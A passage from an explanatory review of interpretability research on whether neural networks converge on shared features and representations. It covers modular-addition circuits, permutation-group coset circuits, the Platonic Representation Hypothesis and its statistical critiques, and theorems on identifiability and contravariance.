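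where ReLU replaces negative values with zero and φ runs once around the circle. Yip and colleagues confirmed the pattern in another 150 transformers. They also found that the networks handle nearly opposite pairs with a weaker set of circles at twice the main frequencies.

To tell the two algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues measured how similarly small changes to the network's internal vectors for a and b affect the output. The effects should match in a Pizza network, which uses only the average of the two vectors, but generally not in a Clock network. This symmetry was 99.37% with uniform attention and 33.36% with learned attention. They also isolated one circle at a time in the uniform-attention network and compared the resulting output scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The two formulas differ by only one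 factor, so a fairly high figure for the Clock formula is expected.

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention:

attention = α · learned + (1 − α) · uniform

As α rose from 0 to 1, the networks switched abruptly from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched at a higher α, perhaps because extra width benefits the ordinary layers more than the attention. Changing α changes the architecture, so the switch doesn't refute strong universality, but it counts against the broader claim that the same circuits form "across models".

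Many networks also fitted neither description neatly. The internal vectors for the numbers formed clean circles in only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In the rest, they formed lines or more complicated curves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circular arrangement a "robust empirical regularity" of studies on modular addition. The strict test Zhong and colleagues used may partly explain the conflict. It requires the main directions of variation to be almost pure cosine waves, so a network that uses circles internally could still fail if these directions mix two frequencies.

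### Cosets and representations

For S5, researchers disagreed about the same kind of network. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated Chughtai and colleagues' setup with 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the rearrangements of six objects. They concluded that the networks do not multiply matrices.

In their account, for example, a unit can check whether the combined rearrangement ab (b followed by a) moves the object in place 1 to place 5. If b moves this object to place j, ab moves it to place 5 only if a moves whatever is in place j to place 5. The unit adds two numbers. The first is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and depends only on the place from which a moves an object to place 5. The second depends only on the place to which b moves the object in place 1, and for each place it is the negative of the first number's value. The two numbers cancel exactly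 when the two places are the same.

A nonzero sum rules out every answer that moves the object in place 1 to place 5. An ordinary unit replaces negative sums with zero and so misses about half of these cases, but a second unit with the signs reversed can detect them. Units for all 25 combinations of starting and finishing place are enough to identify the answer.

A coset is the set formed by combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element. For example, the rearrangements that leave the object in place 1 where it is form a subgroup, and all those that move it to place 2 form one of its cosets. Stander and colleagues tested every unit against every subgroup and found that most units had inputs that were almost constant within each coset of some subgroup. Removing the units without this pattern had no effect on accuracy in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

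They also tested predictions of their account by changing the networks. Reversing the signs of both inputs to the units left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to zero. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because one absolute-value unit can replace two ReLU units, and it reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, whose "matrices" are single numbers. They argued that most of the evidence from Chughtai and colleagues is equally consistent with an algorithm based on cosets. In the standard representation, the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) equals the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. A network that counts these matches therefore produces the same output scores as one that multiplies matrices and takes a trace, so we can't tell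 from the scores which method a network uses.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that both groups had described part of the same structure. In the four-dimensional space of the standard representation, there are five evenly spaced vectors that all 120 matrices merely swap around. Wu and colleagues found that a unit's input weight for an element x has the form

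weight(x) = a · ρ(x)b

where b is one of the five vectors and a is a fixed vector. This is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(x), as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. But ρ(x)b can only be one of the five vectors, so the weight takes at most five values, one for each coset. Wu and colleagues proved that a function has both properties exactly when it has this form, using the vectors appropriate to its representation.

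Their account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues, who found that networks learn the standard representation much more often than standard-sign, although both have four dimensions. A complete circuit needs a unit for every pair of vectors. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for standard-sign, so their circuits need at least 25 and 100 units, respectively.

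Wu and colleagues then tested how much of a network's behaviour their explanation accounts for. They wrote a program that uses the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. If the explanation leaves out something important, the program can't guarantee much. For 45 of 100 S5 networks it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy and ran about three times as fast as checking every input. For roughly half the networks it guaranteed nothing. The coset account alone gave no useful guarantee for any network, though Wu and colleagues say a better proof might give a stronger one.

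In many of the networks without a guarantee, Wu and colleagues found real departures from the proposed circuit. Some lacked units for certain pairs of vectors, and in others the vector a varied between units that should have shared it. Yet all 100 networks had both properties that the earlier papers described, so their individual units were much more alike than their complete circuits. Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not be using the coset circuit, and the results went in the same direction. Passing such tests is therefore only modest evidence that two networks share a mechanism.

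### A shared algorithm at a higher level

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) tried to give a single description of the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits. They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, the sum of 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and when divided by 4. Among the numbers from 0 to 11, the first remainder narrows the answer to the coset {1, 4, 7, 10}, and the second narrows it to the coset {1, 5, 9}. The only number in both is 1, so that is the answer.

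A circle whose frequency divides n carries out such a division. With k = 4 on the 12-hour dial, each hour is a step of 120 degrees, so 1, 4, 7 and 10 land on the same point. A prime modulus such as 67 has no divisors except 1 and itself, but some numbers still land close together. With k = 6, adding 11 to a number moves it 66/67 of the way around the circle, almost back to where it started. The numbers 0, 11, 22 and 33 are therefore neighbours on the circle, and a unit that responds to one of them responds almost as much to the others. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of neighbours an approximate coset.

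In their approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, a network picks a few frequencies, uses each to narrow the answer to approximate cosets, and adds up the results. How many frequencies does it need? If it chooses m of them at random, McCracken and colleagues proved that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

is enough for the right answer to lead every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ (here a number, not a representation). For a lead of 10% with 90% probability, five frequencies are enough when n = 59. When n is 5,900, nine are enough. The number grows with the logarithm of n, as does the largest possible number of factors in the exact theorem.

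McCracken and colleagues tested this on transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, over a wide range of moduli. The number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve as the modulus increased. In the first layer, most units' inputs were close to the sum of one wave in *a* and one in *b*, whether attention was learned or uniform. When the modulus *n* was 66, which has several divisors, the networks tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets.

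Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable vectors for the input numbers were the one clear exception to the logarithmic rule. They learned all the frequencies, about n/2 of them. Adding a layer or trainable vectors reduced the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

They conjecture that networks trained on any finite group will learn coset circuits or approximate versions of them. Their evidence so far comes from modular addition and from Stander and colleagues' work on permutations, and they did not test the many groups in between. They also treat the coset circuits as refuting Chughtai and colleagues, although Wu and colleagues had shown that cosets and representations can describe the same units. The template specifies what the units detect but not how the network computes it, so the Clock and the Pizza can both be versions of it.

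Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that networks with learned and uniform attention do not differ even at the more detailed level. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' released example networks and analyzed all units with the same frequency together. In the Clock as described, attention should place the sums on the rim of a circle. But in both networks, the inputs to these units filled a disc, as the Pizza account predicts, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of their variance. Activity in both was also strongest when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had considered a mark of the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the original Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

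This is good evidence that Zhong and colleagues overstated the difference, but the networks still differ measurably in how their outputs depend on the two inputs, with gradient symmetry of 99% in one and 33% in the other. A third type of network, which receives the vectors for a and b side by side instead of added together, arranged its inputs on a torus, the surface of a ring. A disc is a flattened projection of a torus, so one can again call the arrangements different or treat them as two forms of one family.

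The choice of mathematical description similarly affected conclusions about modular multiplication. Earlier analyses found that networks trained to multiply used nearly all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this finding to analyzing the numbers in the wrong order. For a prime modulus, every nonzero number is a power of some fixed number, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. With the numbers arranged by exponent, a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 uses only a few frequencies, and its algorithm reduces to addition on a circle.

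### Predicting a new network

Whether these networks find the same algorithm depends on how detailed our description of the algorithm is. A more abstract description fits more networks but predicts less about each one.

| Level of detail | What recurs | What one can predict about a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract algorithm | Combining several approximate cosets | Roughly how many frequencies it will use, and that their number grows with log n |
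| Family of features | Waves on a circle, or representations of the group | Which list of features to search, and which weights to test by removing them |
| Circuit | Pizza-like or Clock-like behaviour; the complete S5 circuit | Which behaviour is likely, if the architecture is known; the complete S5 circuit in about half of networks |
| Particular features | Frequencies or representations | For a prime modulus, nothing about which frequencies; for S5, that the standard representation is likely |

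In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) predicted particular features before training began. They reasoned that a network's internal vectors should end up in a part of the available space that respects the task's symmetries and can distinguish every element. For S5, the two smallest candidates are the four-dimensional representations, which each take up 16 of the 120 dimensions.

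They then trained 20 networks from different seeds. By the end, a median of 90.5% of the squared size of the networks' internal vectors lay in the predicted part of the space, up from 13.3% at the start. The same candidate won in all 20 networks, the one that earlier researchers had found in coset circuits. However, eight networks finished training with only 33% to 58% in that part and still answered everything correctly, so the prediction doesn't describe everything a network contains.

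This result is closer to strong universality than what Chughtai and colleagues found in their 50 networks. Part of the difference may come from how Chughtai and colleagues counted representations. They included any whose correlation with the output scores was above 0.005, so two networks could share a main representation and still count as different because of minor ones. Jeong and colleagues also found that the agreement between seeds is easy to disturb. Raising the losing candidate's initial share from the usual 13.3% to 15% made it win in three of ten runs, and raising it to 18% made it win in all ten. They do not know why the usual winner wins, though the smaller circuit that Wu and colleagues described is a plausible reason.

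Jeong and colleagues also predicted how restricting a network's representations would limit its accuracy. If its internal vectors contain only the sign representation, for instance, the network can't distinguish between the 60 even rearrangements, so its accuracy can't exceed 1/60. They calculated these limits for 163 combinations of group, task and restricted representation, and the trained networks' accuracy levelled off an average of 3% from the limit.

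General similarity scores can miss the regularities that make such predictions possible. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares networks trained on addition modulo 31. When networks differed only in seed, their output scores had a correlation of 0.446 and their first hidden layers had a linear CKA of 0.57. Changing the learning rule, the procedure that adjusts the weights, gave correlations between 0.427 and 0.467, so it made no more difference than changing the seed. All the networks solved the task using a few frequencies. The scores are probably moderate because the networks used different frequencies, and waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated.

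The predictions also depend on knowing what the network was trained to do. A network trained only on addition modulo 12 has to learn a method for that modulus, whereas a language model is trained on text that includes months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses a single base-10 addition mechanism for all of these instead of a separate circular one for each. A prediction that the model would use a 12-hour Clock, because small networks learn one, would therefore have been wrong.

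## Do whole representations become more alike as models grow?

Researchers often compare large models by asking whether whole layers arrange the same inputs in similar ways, rather than by matching individual features or algorithms. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that they do, and increasingly so as models become larger and more capable. They expect networks trained on different data, even different kinds such as pictures and text, to converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either should recover that world.

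The Platonic hypothesis concerns how near to one another a model places its inputs, such as whether a lighthouse ends up closer to a pier than to a cow, while the universality hypothesis concerns individual features and circuits. Two models could have all the same distances between inputs without having any matching units, because rotating a layer changes all its units but preserves those distances. They could also use quite different circuits. The Platonic hypothesis also says that models become more alike as they grow. Finding curve detectors in two small networks is evidence for universality, but it doesn't show whether larger networks would have more in common.

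### The original measurements

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training goal and data. They grouped the models by how many of a standard set of visual tasks each could handle, then measured how similar the representations of scene photographs were within each group. Representations were more alike among the capable models than among the weak ones.

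Comparing a vision model with a language model is harder because they can't take the same input. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, giving the pictures to the vision models and the captions to the language models. They computed the mutual nearest neighbours score with k = 10, comparing each picture's 10 nearest pictures with its caption's 10 nearest captions. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Some of the vision models were trained to label photographs, some without labels (such as DINOv2) and some to match pictures with text (CLIP).

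Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP models scored highest, as expected, because they had seen captions in training. But the best score for models trained on one kind of data was about 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

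"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first used CKA to compare models and found only a very weak trend toward greater similarity, even among models of the same kind. It then switched to comparing nearest neighbours, because the exact distance between very dissimilar inputs, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Its main evidence is therefore about which inputs each model places close together.

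### Why would models converge?

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why representations might become more alike. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models trained on more tasks have less room to differ. Larger networks can get closer to the best representation, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, which would keep large networks from using their extra capacity for different complicated ones.

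To describe where the convergence would end, they analyse an idealised world made of separate events, in which every picture and every sentence corresponds to exactly one event. A contrastive learner trains on pairs of observations and learns to tell those that occurred close together from those paired at random. If f(a) is its representation of observation a, the best such learner satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

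where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. Suppose that a and b each make up 1% of observations. Chance alone would pair them 0.01% of the time. If they actually occur together 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 10 and its logarithm is about 2.3. Because pictures and sentences both correspond one-to-one with events, this number is the same for two pictures as for the two matching sentences. The vision learner and the language learner thus end up with the same dot products, apart from the constant.

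The argument fails when a caption omits something the picture shows. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the amount of information two kinds of data share limits how similar the models can become. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions increased the similarity.

Later work casts doubt on size as the main cause. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies models trained to give related observations matching representations. It proves that two such models, trained separately on different kinds of data, reach the same solution up to a rotation if their training pairs relate the same states of the world. In its experiments, one such text model with 109 million parameters agreed with vision models better than language models 660 times its size did. It needed 21.6 million training samples to reach the level of agreement that next-token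 prediction reached with 900 million.

*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) broke down the similarities between objects in 162 vision models into a small set of dimensions and counted how often each one recurred. Neither the models' size and performance nor their architecture, training goal and training data explained which dimensions were universal. This doesn't directly contradict the result for the 78 vision models, since overall similarity could rise with capability while the same dimensions recur at every size. But it doesn't support the idea that scale produces the universal dimensions.

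### Scores that rise by chance

If larger models get higher similarity scores, part of the reason could be how similarity is measured. Gröger and colleagues showed that the width and depth of large models raise the scores even when the models have nothing in common.

To see the effect of width, imagine two layers whose units all produce independent random noise with variance 1. The true covariance between any unit in one layer and any unit in the other is zero. But an estimate from n inputs is never exactly zero, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). With d₁ units in one layer and d₂ in the other, there are d₁d₂ of these estimates:

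expected sum of squared covariances = d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

CKA divides this sum by the two layers' norms, which makes its chance level roughly proportional to d/n when the width d is well below the number of inputs n. For two layers of pure noise and 1,001 inputs, the sum is 10 and the CKA about 0.09 with 100 units per layer, but the sum is 1,000 and the CKA about 0.5 with 1,000 units per layer.

Neighbour scores don't have this problem. Each of the 1,001 inputs has 1,000 possible neighbours. If the layers are unrelated, each of an input's ten nearest neighbours in the first layer has a 10 in 1,000 chance of also being among its ten nearest in the second. The expected score is therefore k/(n − 1) = 0.01, regardless of the layers' width.

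| Chance score with 1,001 inputs | 100 units per layer | 1,000 units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which lowers the chance level of CKA. But in the comparison of vision and language models, the ratio of units to inputs (d/n) ranged from 0.19 to 8, so the widest models had far more units than inputs.

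Depth can raise similarity scores by chance because researchers rarely know in advance which layers to compare, so they usually compare all of them and report the best score. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 give 24 × 32 = 768 pairs, and the best of 768 chance scores is higher than the average one. Gröger and colleagues show that this difference is at most proportional to the square root of log M, where M is the number of pairs. If the 768 scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. For neighbour scores with an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.001, the best would be only about 0.013. Neighbouring layers of a real model resemble each other, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller, but deeper models still have an advantage.

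Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test:

1. Compute the score for all 768 pairs of layers and keep the highest, T.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each picture now goes with the wrong caption. Use the same shuffle for all its layers, recompute all 768 scores and again keep the highest.
3. Repeat this, say, 200 times. Sort the 200 shuffled results together with T, and take the 191st of the 201 as the threshold τ. Unrelated models would exceed it at most 5% of the time.
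4. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

Identical representations still score 1. A neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.013 falls only slightly, to about 0.15, but a CKA of 0.55 with a threshold of 0.5 falls to 0.1.

Gröger and colleagues applied the test to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 captioned pictures as Huh and colleagues. Linear CKA's correlation with the language models' capability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it, and other global scores fell by similar amounts. The correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances showed no agreement above chance, so the models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart the neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods,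 and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), they contacted Huh's team before publishing, and co-author Maria Brbić called the response "very constructive".

The correction weakens the broad version of the hypothesis more than it weakens the original evidence, which was about neighbours. After the correction, global similarity scores no longer rise with capability, but they could still be well above chance for models of every size.

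### Neighbours in a larger collection

In a set of only 1,024 pictures, an input's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that two models can then agree on a neighbour just because the set contains nothing closer. They repeated the measurement with up to a million captioned pictures from Wikipedia and 15 million from another collection. One Wikipedia caption describes a lighthouse on the Dutch island of Schiermonnikoog. Its nearest captions in the larger collection included those for a beach and a map of the same island, which are sensible matches for the text, but the pictures look nothing like a lighthouse.

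In the large collections, the agreement between vision and language models fell almost to zero. The chance level also falls as a collection grows, but with k = 10 it started at only about 0.01, far below the scores of up to 0.16 that Huh and colleagues had reported. Most of the remaining matches were near-duplicate pictures that the researchers had failed to remove. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so scores don't fall to near zero for every pair.

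If k, the number of neighbours, is always 1% of the inputs, agreement stays about the same at every collection size, and the trend with language ability remains. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%, so both Huh and colleagues and Gröger and colleagues measured agreement on broad categories. In a collection of a million pictures, 1% is 10,000, which is too many to be a "local neighbourhood" in the ordinary sense.

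Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend continues in newer models, using 55 language models. When they measured language ability with reasoning and knowledge tests, a line fitted to the original models predicted the newer models' agreement with vision models less accurately than guessing the newer models' average would have. The line did somewhat better when they used text prediction or commonsense completion instead, though many recent models score close to the maximum on such tests. All the comparisons used one family of vision models, DINOv2, which may limit how high the agreement score can go.

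Missing information in the captions explains only part of the gap. In the revised version of *Back into Plato's Cave*, longer captions narrowed it only until they reached about 100 to 250 words. On ImageNet pictures, CKA between vision and language models reached 83% to 92% of its value for two vision models. A stricter score, which correlates the two models' distances for all pairs of inputs, reached only 51% to 58%. The two kinds of model share the few high-variance directions that dominate CKA. Both also represent finer distinctions consistently, but organise them differently.

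Agreement drops when a picture has several valid captions, and the first version listed this as evidence against convergence. The revised version more cautiously attributes the drop to the measurement, which can't distinguish real disagreement from a difference in how densely pictures and captions are packed.

Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, the senior author of the original paper, for discussing their disagreements. Isola had already told Quanta Magazine, in *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), that no single paper could settle the question. He also said he finds cases where models converge more compelling than cases where they may not. In the same article, Alexei Efros, who co-authored the critique and had advised three of the four original authors, objected that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design.

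### Agreement without shared reasoning

Models might represent a problem similarly and still solve it differently. Usama and Chang (2026) tested this in *Convergence Without Understanding* with 16 language models from eight families and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. In each model, they found the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 up to that layer and 0.274 after it. The drop was larger than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs they compared.

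The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). If convergence came from representing reality accurately, they should be more alike on the problems they got right. Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest an explanation, which they came up with after seeing the result: arithmetic allows few correct methods, so the models that succeed have to resemble one another.

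Their CKA scores are uncorrected, and they come from at most a few hundred problems and layers with thousands of units, a combination that makes chance scores highest. Networks with random weights scored higher (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). A permutation test would not remove all of this inflation, because two untrained networks that receive the same text are not independent. The absolute scores are therefore not evidence that training made the models alike. The differences between scores are more credible, because the groups of hard and easy problems were of similar size and a nearest-neighbour measure gave the same ordering. Width is also unlikely to explain the drop in later layers, since all of a transformer's layers have the same number of units.

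Whether the models reason differently is less certain. A classifier trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly was right 66% of the time on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions it relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. But a model could represent a question's difficulty without using that information to answer it, so the small effect is weak evidence about how the model produces its answers. Usama and Chang show that similarity in the early layers doesn't carry over to the later ones, but they did not compare the steps of the models' reasoning.

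### Convergence on what?

*Reality and Practice*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts the evidence of convergence and the mathematics but rejects the Platonic interpretation. The scores compare representations only through the relations among inputs. In the idealised world, models also converge on a relation, which is how often observations occur together in the data. The mathematics does not refer to an ideal object behind the observations, so Plato's picture is an addition to it.

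The paper offers an alternative based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. On this view, categories are useful ways of compressing experience, and their members share overlapping resemblances rather than a single essence. Pictures and words go together because people use them together, within limits set by the physical world. As people's practices change, the arrangement that models converge on should change too.

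Huh and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, noting that an "event" can be any variable that indexes observations, not just a state of the world. The two readings then agree about the formula but differ over what produces the statistics. If the relational reading is right, models trained on the pictures and texts of another century might converge just as strongly on a different arrangement. *The Concept of Representation in ML* questions the same step from the philosophy of mind, arguing that "representation" has slipped from an engineering term into a claim about something like mental content.

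### What survives

The best-supported claim is that more capable language models represent inputs in broad groups that more closely match those in vision models. This trend remains after the correction for width and depth, but it seems to level off in recent models and doesn't hold for fine distinctions.

Researchers still disagree about whether the shared structure is local. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues varied two things at once, because their neighbour scores are local and ignore distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global score that ignores distances. For each model, it joins all n inputs into one tree with the smallest possible total length. The score is the share of the n − 1 links that appears in both models' trees. This score also stayed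 above chance after calibration and generally rose with capability.

The tree is less global than it sounds. It always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of all the links. The comparison of distances is more informative. You and colleagues gave each shared link a weight

w = exp(−|log(D₁/D₂)| / τ)

where D₁ and D₂ are its lengths in the two models after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. Agreement weakened as they lowered τ, for neighbours and for trees alike. With τ = 1, a link that is 10% longer in one model keeps 91% of its weight, but with τ = 0.01 it keeps less than 0.01%. The strict versions demand nearly identical distances, so their low scores don't rule out a rough agreement about distance.

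*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) finds that representations in different language models are strongly similar in their overall layout of sentences, but less similar in local neighbourhoods. Gröger and colleagues found the reverse when comparing vision and language models.

Causal evidence also suggests that language models share some of this layout. *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took one model's activations at the word "France", rotated and rescaled them, and substituted them for another model's activations at "Germany" in the prompt "The capital of Germany is". If the transfer works, the second model answers "Paris". Across 12 models from eight families, the median success rate was 41%, compared with 55% when the second model's own activations for "France" were used. More flexible mappings rarely did better.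 A rotation with a single change of scale preserves all relative distances, so these models must arrange such facts in roughly the same way. When only the 256 directions of greatest variation in each model were kept, the transfer retained a median of 74% of its accuracy, which suggests that much of the shared arrangement occupies a small part of the activation space.

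## Does recurrence show more than shared data and shared design?

Suppose two language models arrange the names of countries in the same way. The arrangement might reflect how the countries really differ, or both models might have learned it from the same web pages, or the transformer design might favour it. To choose between these explanations, we need to know what each predicts when something about the training changes.

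| Proposed cause | Why a feature would recur | A change that should remove it | A change that should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure in the world | Any good model of the subject needs the feature | Data from a world that lacks the structure | Different texts or pictures of the same world |
| Training data | The networks learn from the same examples, including the same errors and gaps | Separately collected data | A new architecture with the same data |
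| Architecture | The design makes some computations easy | A different architecture | New data with the same architecture |
| Bias towards simple solutions | Many solutions exist, but training tends to reach the simplest | A training procedure without that bias | New data with the same simplest solution |
| Scarcity of solutions | Few networks of that size can do the task at all | An easier task or a much larger network | Another training procedure that performs as well |

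A feature or circuit can recur for several reasons at once. Induction heads, for instance, depend on both the data and the architecture, since they need training text with enough repeated pairs of tokens and, in ordinary transformers, at least two layers.

### Hard tasks and scarce solutions

The scarcity explanation comes from neuroscience. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, proposed it to explain why networks trained only to label photographs can predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. Their contravariance principle is that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and the more likely any two solutions are to resemble each other. For example, many networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into a thousand categories.

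Cao and Yamins call task A harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. A therefore has no more solutions than B, but its solutions aren't necessarily more alike, because even a few solutions can be very different from one another. The definition also leaves most pairs of tasks unranked. For example, a network that can add modulo 113 can't necessarily add modulo 59, or vice versa, so neither task is harder by this definition.

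Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the principle into theorems. Their first theorem concerns two networks in which a linear map (plus a constant) relates each of two successive layers in one network to its counterpart in the other. It gives conditions under which single units must match as well. The proof for ReLU units relies on the kink in a unit's output where its input crosses zero. A linear map can't erase a kink, so any kink that affects the next layer of one network must also occur in the other. This leads to a lower limit:

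share of units with an exact match ≥ m/d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the fewest that any network of that design can use there and still perform the task well. If a task needs at least 600 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 60% of them have a counterpart.

The second theorem assumes a linear match only at the last compared layer. If neither network has redundant units, the earlier layers then match too, down to single units. Exceptions exist, but they have zero probability if the weights are spread evenly over all possible values. Training doesn't produce weights like that. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it makes the exceptions more likely, and whether real networks are free of redundant units. When two networks match only approximately, the error can grow with each layer further back. If it doubled at each layer, it would be about a thousand times larger after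 ten layers.

GPT-2 doesn't seem to meet these conditions. The theory covers the ordinary units inside transformer blocks, and when Gurnee and colleagues compared these units across copies of GPT-2 medium, only about 1.3% had a close match. Yamins and Nayebi expect that real tasks often require a moderate or high share of a layer's units. If so, the copies' layers must be too far from a linear match for the theorem to apply. Otherwise, the limit m/d is low, and the theorem guarantees little about these models even if it applies.

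Recurrent networks provide more encouraging evidence. Yamins and Nayebi cite Huang and colleagues, who found that harder tasks made these networks' internal dynamics more similar across seeds but their weights less similar.

Networks can learn the same solution because few solutions exist or because training favours simple ones. The S5 networks discussed earlier are an example of the second. The six-dimensional representation would be enough on its own, yet none of the 50 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained used it, and training kept reaching solutions with smaller representations.

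### What theorems can guarantee

Identifiability theorems start from a model's outputs and work back to its internals. Most language models and classifiers compute the probability of an output y for an input x as

p(y|x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where f(x) is the last layer's activations, g(y) is a list of weights for output y, and the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Comparing y with a fixed output y₀ removes the sum:

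log [p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)] = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

If f(x) has M entries, the comparisons for M outputs y give M linear equations. These determine f(x) from the probabilities and the weights if the differences g(y) − g(y₀) span all M dimensions. If a second model gives the same probabilities, the left-hand sides are the same, so f(x) = A f′(x), where f′(x) is the second model's last layer and the matrix A is the same for every input. GPT-2 should easily meet the spanning condition because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. *All or None* (2024) drops this condition and the requirement that both models have the same number of dimensions, but its result is a looser kind of equivalence.

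This result is weaker than universality because it covers only the last layer and allows A to mix the units in any way. It also requires exactly equal probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee similar representations. For example, two image classifiers could arrange the same five labels around a circle in different orders. If both are almost certain of the right label for every picture, their outputs differ only in the tiny probabilities they give to wrong labels, which depend on which labels are neighbours. As the classifiers become more confident, these probabilities shrink towards zero, so the outputs become almost identical while the arrangements remain just as different.

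In practice, Nielsen and colleagues found CIFAR-10 classifiers that performed about equally well but had quite different representations, apparently for this reason. They also defined a stricter measure of distance between outputs, based on log probabilities, and proved that models close by this measure must have similar last layers. A language model's outputs probably constrain its last layer more than a confident classifier's do, because several next tokens are often plausible.

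Another theorem derives features from symmetry. In *Harmonics of Learning*, Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) considered networks whose output stays the same when a group acts on the input. An example is a unit with 12 weights, one for each hour on a clock, where moving every input forward by an hour leaves the output unchanged.

1. Moving the inputs forward has the same effect as moving the weights back, so the shifted weights compute the same function as the original ones.
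2. The theorem assumes that two sets of weights of equal size can compute the same function only if they differ by a rotation. For a unit with complex weights, this means turning all of them through one angle θ.
3. Each weight is therefore the previous one turned through θ. Twelve steps lead back to the first weight, so 12θ must be a whole number of full turns.

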